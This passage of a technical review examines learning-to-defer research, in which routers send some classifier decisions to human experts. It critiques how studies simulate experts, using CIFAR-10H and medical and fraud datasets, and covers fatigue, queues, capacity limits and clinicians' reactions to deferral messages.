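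### The first result, from 2020

With Mozannar and Sontag's sampled expert, their joint method reached 96.29% system accuracy and the confidence method reached 95.09%. The expert alone was right 95.22% of the time, so always asking the expert would have done about as well as the confidence method and about one point worse than the joint method.

Workers had labelled only the test images, so Mozannar and Sontag used half of those to learn about the expert and the other half for testing. They repeated this with ten random splits. To use the 50,000 training images too, they trained a model to predict whether the expert would get each one wrong, then treated its predictions as if they were the expert's actual results. A simpler version without these predictions reached 96.03%, so the predictions added only about a quarter of a percentage point.

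*No Need for Learning to Defer?* also needed expert answers for the training images. It generated them from the workers' overall confusion rates, which are how often they mistook one class for another. If workers labeled 4% of cat images as dogs, a simulated worker would label any cat image as a dog with probability 0.04, however clear the image. A router trained on these answers can learn that people find cats harder than horses, but not which cats they find hard. This could put the learned routers at a disadvantage, because the paper compares them with a method that needs no such training.

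### Pools of five to twenty annotators

Montreuil and colleagues used CIFAR-10H to compare six joint losses, including their own decoupled loss. They trained a ResNet-12 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set and then froze it, so each loss trained only a final layer on the network's 256 output features. They split the 10,000 images with human labels into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. For each run they picked 5, 10 or 20 workers at random, and averaged the results over five draws.

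The first three numeric columns give system accuracy in percent. The last two are for pools of 20, with classifier accuracy measured on all test images.

| Loss | 5 annotators | 10 annotators | 20 annotators | Classifier accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 88.9 | 53.0 |
| One-versus-all | 95.9 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 89.0 | 33.5 |
| PiCCE | 95.4 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 89.0 | 39.9 |
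| Shared softmax | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 74.2 | 18.3 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 95.9 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 47.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 95.0 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 100 |

Systems trained with each of the six losses beat the classifier alone by about 6 or 7 points. But the one trained with the mean-absolute-error loss does so by deferring every image, and the asymmetric softmax defers almost every image with 20 annotators. The decoupled loss beats deferring every image by only 1.0 to 1.3 points.

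Its lead over the next-best loss is even smaller, at 0.1 points with 5 or 10 annotators and 0.5 points with 20. On 2,000 test images, that is about 2 and 10 images. The standard deviations over the five draws range from 0.2 to 0.8 points, so this experiment can't show which of the better losses is best.

Calling these experts real human annotators, as the paper does, is also a problem. Each worker labelled only 200 of the 10,000 images, so about 98% of each annotator's answers had to be filled in. If workers received images at random, about two thirds of the images would have no real answer from any of the 20 annotators.

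Montreuil and colleagues fill in the missing answers with what they call a smoothed class-prior prediction. A prediction based only on how common each class is would be right about one time in ten. But the system that defers every image to the expert is right about 95% of the time, so the filled-in answers must somehow use the true label, as a synthetic expert's do. The experiment is therefore mostly a test with synthetic experts that are about as accurate as people.

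### Which findings recur?

Montreuil and colleagues had also tested the same losses on CIFAR-10 with redundant synthetic experts, who were right at most 70% of the time. The losses rank almost identically in the two experiments. With the smallest pools, the only difference is that one-versus-all and the asymmetric softmax tie for second place when the experts are human annotators. With the largest pools, only the shared softmax and the asymmetric softmax swap places.

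The gap between the best and worst losses, however, shrinks from about 22 points to 1.3. Several losses defer too many images in both experiments, but this does far less harm when the experts are good. In the synthetic experiment, an unnecessary deferral replaces a classifier that is right about 91% of the time with an expert that is right 70% of the time. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, it replaces an 89% classifier with a 95% expert.

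With human answers, as with synthetic experts, the mean-absolute-error loss produces a system that defers everything and a classifier that is no better than guessing. The shared softmax still defers more than most of the other losses. PiCCE, which rewards only one correct expert per image, still keeps its coverage steady as the pool of experts grows.

High system accuracy can also hide a broken classifier. With 20 annotators, the shared softmax's classifier averaged 74.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 33.1 points, which is consistent with four runs near 89% and one near 15%. One-versus-all seems to have failed similarly with 10 annotators, where the figures suggest one run at about 44%. System accuracy barely fell in either case because the experts labeled most of the images.

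Other findings can't be tested well with this design. Synthetic experiments suggest that PiCCE can ignore a specialist whenever a generalist gets ahead early in training. Testing this with people would first require finding specialists, which is hard because each worker labelled only 20 images per class. For a worker who is 95% accurate on a class, the standard error would be about 5 points. The design also can't show whether adding experts damages the features a network learns, since the features were frozen.

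*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests more directly whether results carry over from simulated to human answers. Images arrive in sequences of 50 steps, and the expert's accuracy changes along the way. The simulated expert used in training follows the accuracy curves of real CIFAR-10H workers, but its chance of being right depends only on the time step. The study then replays the workers' actual answers, which also depend on how hard they found each image. The new method's gains carried over, which is good evidence that a router can learn something useful from a simplified expert, at least when that expert's accuracy is based on real workers' records.

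### Changing the data so that deferral helps

CIFAR-10H is an awkward test of deferral because either the classifier or the person is usually better at almost everything. An average worker is right about 95% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag's human–AI system reached 96.29%, but a stronger network that they chose not to use reaches 96.2% alone. With a weaker classifier, like the one Montreuil and colleagues used, asking a person every time comes close to the best result. Researchers can make deferral more useful by weakening the classifier, the people or both.

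In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) studied online deferral, in which inputs arrive one at a time and the system finds out only whether the answer it chose was right. For CIFAR-10H, they divided the human labels into three groups and treated each group as an expert that answers with a random label from that group.

They then added noise so that each expert was good at only four classes. The first knows frogs, horses, ships and trucks; the second, airplanes, automobiles, birds and trucks; and the third, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. None of them knows dogs. Their accuracies fell to 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2%, which is about what a 95% accurate worker would score by guessing on the other six classes:

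$$0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.1=0.44$$

These experts are therefore much like the synthetic specialists in other studies, with a small amount of human error inside their domains.

Dang and colleagues also added visual noise to the classifier's images, to make consulting the experts "meaningful", but the workers had labelled the clean originals. Part of the experts' advantage therefore comes from seeing clearer images, which could happen in practice if a person can examine something the model can't.

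Their method reached 65.2% accuracy. A simple baseline, which uses the classifier's answer if it is at least 50% confident and otherwise picks an expert at random, reached 61.5%. The experts their method chose were right 58% to 80% of the time, compared with 35% to 43% for those picked at random, so the router had clearly learned something about which experts are good at which images. But the researchers had created those differences in skill by altering the workers' answers, and sending every image to a worker whose answers were unaltered would have given about 95% accuracy.

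The new method also sent about 95% of the images to experts. The published averages imply that the baseline's classifier handled about 45% of the images and got roughly 88% of those right. A system that used the classifier as the baseline did and chose experts as the new method did might have beaten both.

### Other recorded human answers

Mozannar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing seven methods on synthetic experts and five datasets with human answers:

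| Dataset | Examples | What people judged | Where the person's answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | Small photographs | Collected separately from the true label |
| ImageNet-16H | 1,200 | Photographs in 16 classes, at four noise levels | Collected separately from the true label |
| COMPAS | 1,000 | Whether a defendant would reoffend | Collected separately from the true label |
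| Hate speech | 25,000 | Tweets | One of several annotators, chosen at random |
| NIH chest X-rays | 4,000 | Four conditions | One of several annotators, chosen at random |

On CIFAR-10 with synthetic experts, their own loss beat the next-best method by an average of 0.8 points. On the human datasets, they describe it only as competitive with the best of the other methods. Most of these datasets are too small to tell whether the advantage carries over to people. They used 20% of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 240 images from ImageNet-16H. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on a test set that size is 2.6 points, about three times the lead they found with synthetic experts.

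The human–AI system was often more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone. But on two of the four X-ray tasks, detecting fractures and detecting nodules or masses, no method beat the person, and the paper's own method learned to defer to the person.

For the hate speech and X-ray data, the true label is the annotators' consensus, which can make an individual annotator look more accurate than they are. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is independently right 80% of the time, and the majority answer becomes the label. Each person then agrees with the label 84% of the time, because their own vote helped to decide it. A router trained on such data may learn to defer too often.

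A dataset doesn't need to sample from a crowd if the same people label everything. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a study of deferral for marking out regions in medical images, uses both synthetic experts and existing annotations by individual clinicians. The same clinician is the expert in all the one-expert tests, and the same three clinicians are the experts in all the three-expert tests. Because each expert's answers come from one person, a router can learn that person's habits.

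CIFAR-10 also has human labels for its training images. According to TensorFlow's *cifar10 n* page, the CIFAR-10N dataset provides several for each image. Its source paper, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, raises a similar concern about research on training with wrong labels, because methods are usually tested on artificial errors and it is unclear how well these represent human mistakes. A deferral study could train a router on the CIFAR-10N labels and test it on CIFAR-10H, without inventing answers for the 50,000 training images. The two sets of labels come from separate projects, so the study would also have to check whether the two groups of people make similar mistakes.

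## What does work with real people involve that a simulated expert leaves out?

Even recorded human answers don't show how deferral can change people's performance. The CIFAR-10H workers labelled their images before any router existed, so their answers can't reflect fatigue or overload from deferred images, or the effect of being told that a model had deferred an image. A few studies model these effects, and a few measure them.

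### Fatigue

A synthetic expert is usually as accurate on its ten-thousandth image as on its first. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate a person who tires. They cite the example of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical.

Let $\rho$ be the number of images the router has sent to the person so far in a session of $L$ images. The person's accuracy first rises with practice, from $w_0$ to a peak $w_{\text{peak}}$. After the peak it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor, $w_{\text{base}}$:

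$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}}$$

The decline is half complete after $\bar\rho L$ deferred images, and $k$ sets its steepness. Only deferred images cause fatigue, and the person starts every session without any.

For CIFAR-100, each session has 200 images, and the settings of the person's accuracy curve vary at random between sessions. With every setting in the middle of its range, the person is right 80% of the time at the start, 90% after a dozen deferred images, 84% after 50 and 51% after 100. The classifier is right 65% of the time, so the person becomes less accurate than the classifier after about 78 images. A person who labelled all 200 would average about 61%. If the person labelled 78 images picked at random and the classifier labelled the rest, their combined accuracy would be about 72%.

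FALCON, Zhang and colleagues' method, gives the router a count of the person's workload. It uses reinforcement learning to train the router to maximize correct answers over a session while keeping the number of deferrals within set limits. The comparison includes an expert-agnostic method by Strong and others, which estimates each person's accuracy on each class. The scores below are system accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. In the last three columns, each method was trained on the same fatigue pattern used to test it.

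| Method | Varied fatigue | Barely tires | Normal fatigue | Rapid fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 74.0 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 70.9 | 78.2 | 72.7 | 66.8 |
| Madras and colleagues | 70.5 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 67.4 |
| Tailor and colleagues | 71.0 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 64.8 |
| Strong and others | 66.3 | 73.5 | 67.9 | 64.0 |

FALCON's lead over the next-best method grows from 0.8 points with a person who barely tires to 5.0 points with one who tires quickly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FALCON's ability to detect when the person has become unreliable and defer less.

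That explanation doesn't fit their simulation well. The simulated person's accuracy depends only on how many images they have already labelled. If two routers each defer 80 images in a session, the person is expected to get the same number right for both, whichever images they are and whenever they arrive. Any difference in the routers' expected accuracy must then come from which images they leave to the classifier. The best choice is to defer the 80 that the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Confidence thresholding tries to do this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

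A workload count would help a router decide how many images to defer, but in this comparison the coverage fixes that number, so most of FALCON's lead must come from something else. It may come from how the rivals were trained, which seems to use a person who labels every image in the session and so tires sooner than the one in the test. The comparison also lacks a random-deferral baseline, which with the mid-range curve would score about 68 in the first column, only about 3 points below the best rival.

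Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on simulated people. They took one fatigue curve from a study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON also beat its rivals with this curve on images of colon tissue. But the simulation still assigned errors at random, whereas a tired reader might keep recognising obvious cases and start to miss subtle ones. Which images the reader received would then matter much more, and a router that tracked the workload could save the subtle ones for a fresh reader.

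### Queues and limited capacity

A synthetic expert also answers at once, however many images arrive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that passes some questions to experts who can fall behind. The penalty is 1 for each wrong answer from the model, 0.25 for each review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. One question arrives per round, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds.

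Without a queue, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 0.75. With $b$ questions already waiting, the threshold for the last question of a run works out as

$$1-0.25-\frac{0.03}{0.35}\,(b+0.65)$$

That is 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.52 with two questions waiting and 0.35 with four. A question that the system has a 60% chance of answering correctly should therefore go to an expert when the queue is empty, but not when two questions are waiting. Earlier in a run, the system also has to account for how a deferral would delay later questions.

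The queue also limits what the system can learn. It gets feedback on the model's answers only for questions that it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. Suppose the model is right half the time at a certain level of reported confidence. There is a one-in-eight chance that it will be right on all of the first three such questions that experts review. A system that relied on this record would stop deferring questions at that confidence level, and would then never get the feedback that could correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

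The tests used two sets of mathematics questions and one set of medical questions. The model generated 20 answers to each question, and its confidence was the share that agreed. One baseline treated this share as the chance of being right. It did fairly well on mathematics, but on the medical questions its avoidable loss was 20 to 65 times that of the best version of the new method. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy there, since even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The experts in these tests are always right and never tire, so the results concern only the queue.

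People can review only a limited number of cases, and this matters even when nobody has to wait. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud detection, where analysts might review only 5% of purchases. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, ordinary learning to defer sends that analyst every case it defers.

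Suppose half of the deferred cases are hard, and each of two analysts can take half of the total. The first is right on 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, and the second on 94% and 60%. Together they are right 92% of the time if the first takes the hard cases and the second takes the easy ones, but only 77.5% of the time if they swap. The better analyst should get the cases where their advantage is largest, so the router has to assign the batch as a whole rather than case by case.

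Fraud analysts often see a model's score before they decide. Leitão and colleagues also point out that a jointly trained classifier may do badly on the cases it usually defers, so its score can't help the analysts with those cases.

### Learning about a person from few decisions

Most of these methods require every expert's answer to every training image, which real teams can rarely supply. In a team of ten fraud analysts, having everyone review every deferred case would cut the team's capacity to a tenth. Leitão and colleagues explain that existing records are a poor substitute, because analysts usually see the cases on which the model was least confident. Their performance on those cases may be a poor guide to their performance on the others.

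Staff also change. Tailor and colleagues' router can adapt to a new person without retraining because it receives a sample of that person's past decisions. They suggest that a radiologist could provide this sample by diagnosing a few old cases before starting a shift. One version of the router gives more weight to past decisions on similar images, so an expert with a poor overall record can still receive the images they are good at. They trained the router with ten synthetic experts, and half of the experts they tested it with were new. When a new expert had no sample, the classifier handled nearly 99% of the images. This is cautious if the classifier is good, but it would make little use of a skilled new expert.

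This method still needs many labels from the experts used in training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces that number in two steps. First, a network uses a few of an expert's answers to predict which other images the expert would label correctly. Second, these predictions fill in the missing answers, and the router of Tailor and colleagues trains on the completed set.

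With 100 labels per expert on CIFAR-10, the best version reached 89.1% system accuracy. The classifier alone, a deliberately small network, reached 76.3%, and a router that ignored which expert was available reached 85.8%.

These synthetic experts are unusually easy to learn about, though. Each is always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so one labelled image per class would show which classes it gets right. A real person might be right on 90% of cats and 70% of dogs. With ten labelled images of each, the measured difference would average 20 points, with a standard error of about 17 points, so it often wouldn't show which animal the person is better at. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clean initial sample, in which the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on any given type of image.

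The gain also depends on how much the experts know. The eight-class setting was chosen because deferral is worthwhile when experts know that many classes. With experts who know five classes, the two versions that adapt best to the individual scored more than 4 points above the classifier alone, while the other two methods scored about 4 points below it. With experts who know only two classes, all four methods did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 points.

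### How people react to deferral

The ideal rule assumes that an expert is just as likely to be right after learning that the model declined the case. Several experiments have tested this assumption with people.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which can be difficult to tell when the animal is distant or camouflaged. Volunteers had been right on 96.1% of such photographs and the model on 97.2%. The system deferred only the roughly 1% on which the model was least reliable, so the people working with it would see disproportionately hard images.

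Each participant judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four conditions. They saw no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the message and the prediction. The images were assigned to the conditions at random, so image difficulty can't explain the differences in accuracy. Telling participants about the deferral without showing them the prediction significantly raised their accuracy.

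Bondi and colleagues chose images so that the model was right on half of them, which helps explain why its prediction was no help. The benefit of the deferral message is harder to explain, but the message may have prompted people to look more carefully. If so, the benefit could wear off in a real system of this kind, where every image would carry the same message.

A deferral message had a less favorable effect on doctors' decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to choose treatments. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

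Every clinician treated three patients without a model and then six with one. Of these clinicians, 125 saw all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. Three of the six patients had at least one prediction that was hidden from the second group.

On the conditions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without a model and 50% when they saw its predictions. Withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat conditions that needed treatment significantly more often than they did without a model. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice.

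The clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They always saw the cases without a model first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison with those cases. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem, because Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to the groups.

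The usual deferral loss would not reflect this shift, because it assigns a loss of 1 to every error. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily. A system could therefore make fewer errors in total and still be worse for patients.

People may also respond differently to help they didn't ask for. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), the person always makes the final decision, and the router decides only when to show a model's advice. The paper reports two studies with 545 participants in total. Each participant classified 20 items, either noisy photographs or emails that might be fraudulent. For some participants the router chose when to give advice, and the others asked for it themselves, on up to 6 or 14 items.

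| | Photographs, router chose | Photographs, participant chose | Emails, router chose | Emails, participant chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Advice followed | 91% | 93% | 85% | 96% |

The router's choices produced significantly higher accuracy on photographs but not on emails, where participants followed unrequested advice much less often than advice they had asked for. If the model's prediction had replaced the participant's answer whenever the router showed it, accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82%. Participants may not have been reacting entirely to who chose, because people who ask for advice on an email are probably less sure about it and so more willing to follow the advice.

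Such messages did not make a difference in every experiment. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that Hemmer and others found that AI delegation improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it. People's reactions seem to vary in size and direction with the task and the message, so a single correction to a simulated expert's accuracy wouldn't cover them all.

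### Measuring the effect of deferral in use

A researcher running a benchmark knows what both the classifier and the expert would have answered for every image, but a deployed system usually records only the answer of whichever one the router chose.

Comparing people's accuracy on deferred cases with the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps is misleading, because people receive the harder cases. Suppose people are right on 80% of their cases and the classifier is right on 95% of its own. People look worse, but if the classifier would have been right on only 60% of the deferred cases, deferral raises accuracy on them by 20 points.

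Causal inference treats this as a problem of potential outcomes. Each case has one potential outcome if the classifier answers and one if the person does, and the effect of deferral is the difference between them. Palomba and others (2025) use this kind of reasoning to evaluate deferral systems. In one of their scenarios, the model's prediction is available for every case. Once the true labels are known, the effect on deferred cases is easy to calculate because the person's answer is also recorded. Saving the model's prediction usually takes almost no effort.

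Finding out what people would have done with the cases the classifier kept is more expensive. One option is to send people a small random sample of those cases. If the classifier keeps 8,000 cases a day, a 1% sample would produce 2,400 human answers in 30 days, enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90% with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Another option is to compare cases just above and just below the router's cut-off. These cases are nearly alike except for who answered them, so a jump in accuracy at the cut-off estimates the effect of deferral there. This comparison provides little information about cases far from the cut-off.

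Giacchetta and colleagues faced the same problem in estimating when advice helps, because nobody can decide the same case for the first time both with and without advice. They used different people for the two conditions and estimated the effect for an average person. They list the assumptions this requires, including that cases of every kind appear in both conditions and that a person's decision on one case doesn't depend on what happened in the others. A router that never defers cases the model is confident about violates the first assumption. Fatigue violates the second, since each deferral can lower the person's accuracy on the next case.

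Sometimes the true label is missing as well. Leitão and colleagues give the example of a purchase that an analyst declines. Nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, so nobody can tell whether the analyst was right.

### The case for simulated experts

Simulation avoids these measurement problems because the researcher knows both potential outcomes for every image. It also costs far less than an experiment with people. The 259 clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues treated 2,331 cases, of which only 777 were the AI-assisted cases that mattered most.

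Simulation can also isolate one mechanism. Zhang and colleagues left out recovery during a session to study fatigue alone, and Saketos and colleagues made their experts infallible so that only the queue and the model's reliability mattered. Ramgolam and colleagues defend their synthetic experts as controlled and reproducible. Because the rules are explicit, other people can check whether a result follows from them. For example, one can tell from the fatigue benchmark's rules that the timing of deferrals makes no difference once their number is fixed.

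Experiments with people may still simulate the router. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses, rather than a learned router, to decide which predictions to withhold, and arranged for about 11% of the withheld predictions to be right. A real system wouldn't have the correct diagnoses, but using them let the researchers study how clinicians react to deferral without also testing how well a router finds the model's errors.

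Studying mechanisms in isolation can miss how they interact. A tired expert may work more slowly, which lengthens the queue, and a long queue may make the expert hurry. A router that sends people only hard cases may tire them sooner than one that mixes in easy ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that every image is equally tiring, although they acknowledge that difficult ones probably demand more effort.

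Richer simulations, such as OpenL2D, a framework for generating synthetic experts, and FiFAR, a simulated dataset of fraud reviews, combine individual biases, capacity limits and errors that depend on features of the case. One expert might be too suspicious of large purchases and able to review only a limited number of cases a day. A router then has to learn something about each expert that it couldn't learn from the true label alone.

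Experiments with people could supply the settings for such simulations. For example, a simulated doctor could be set to miss more treatments after a deferral message, with the increase taken from the clinicians' results. Before working with real doctors, researchers could then test whether a router that allows for this reaction makes better choices than one that assumes the doctor's accuracy never changes.
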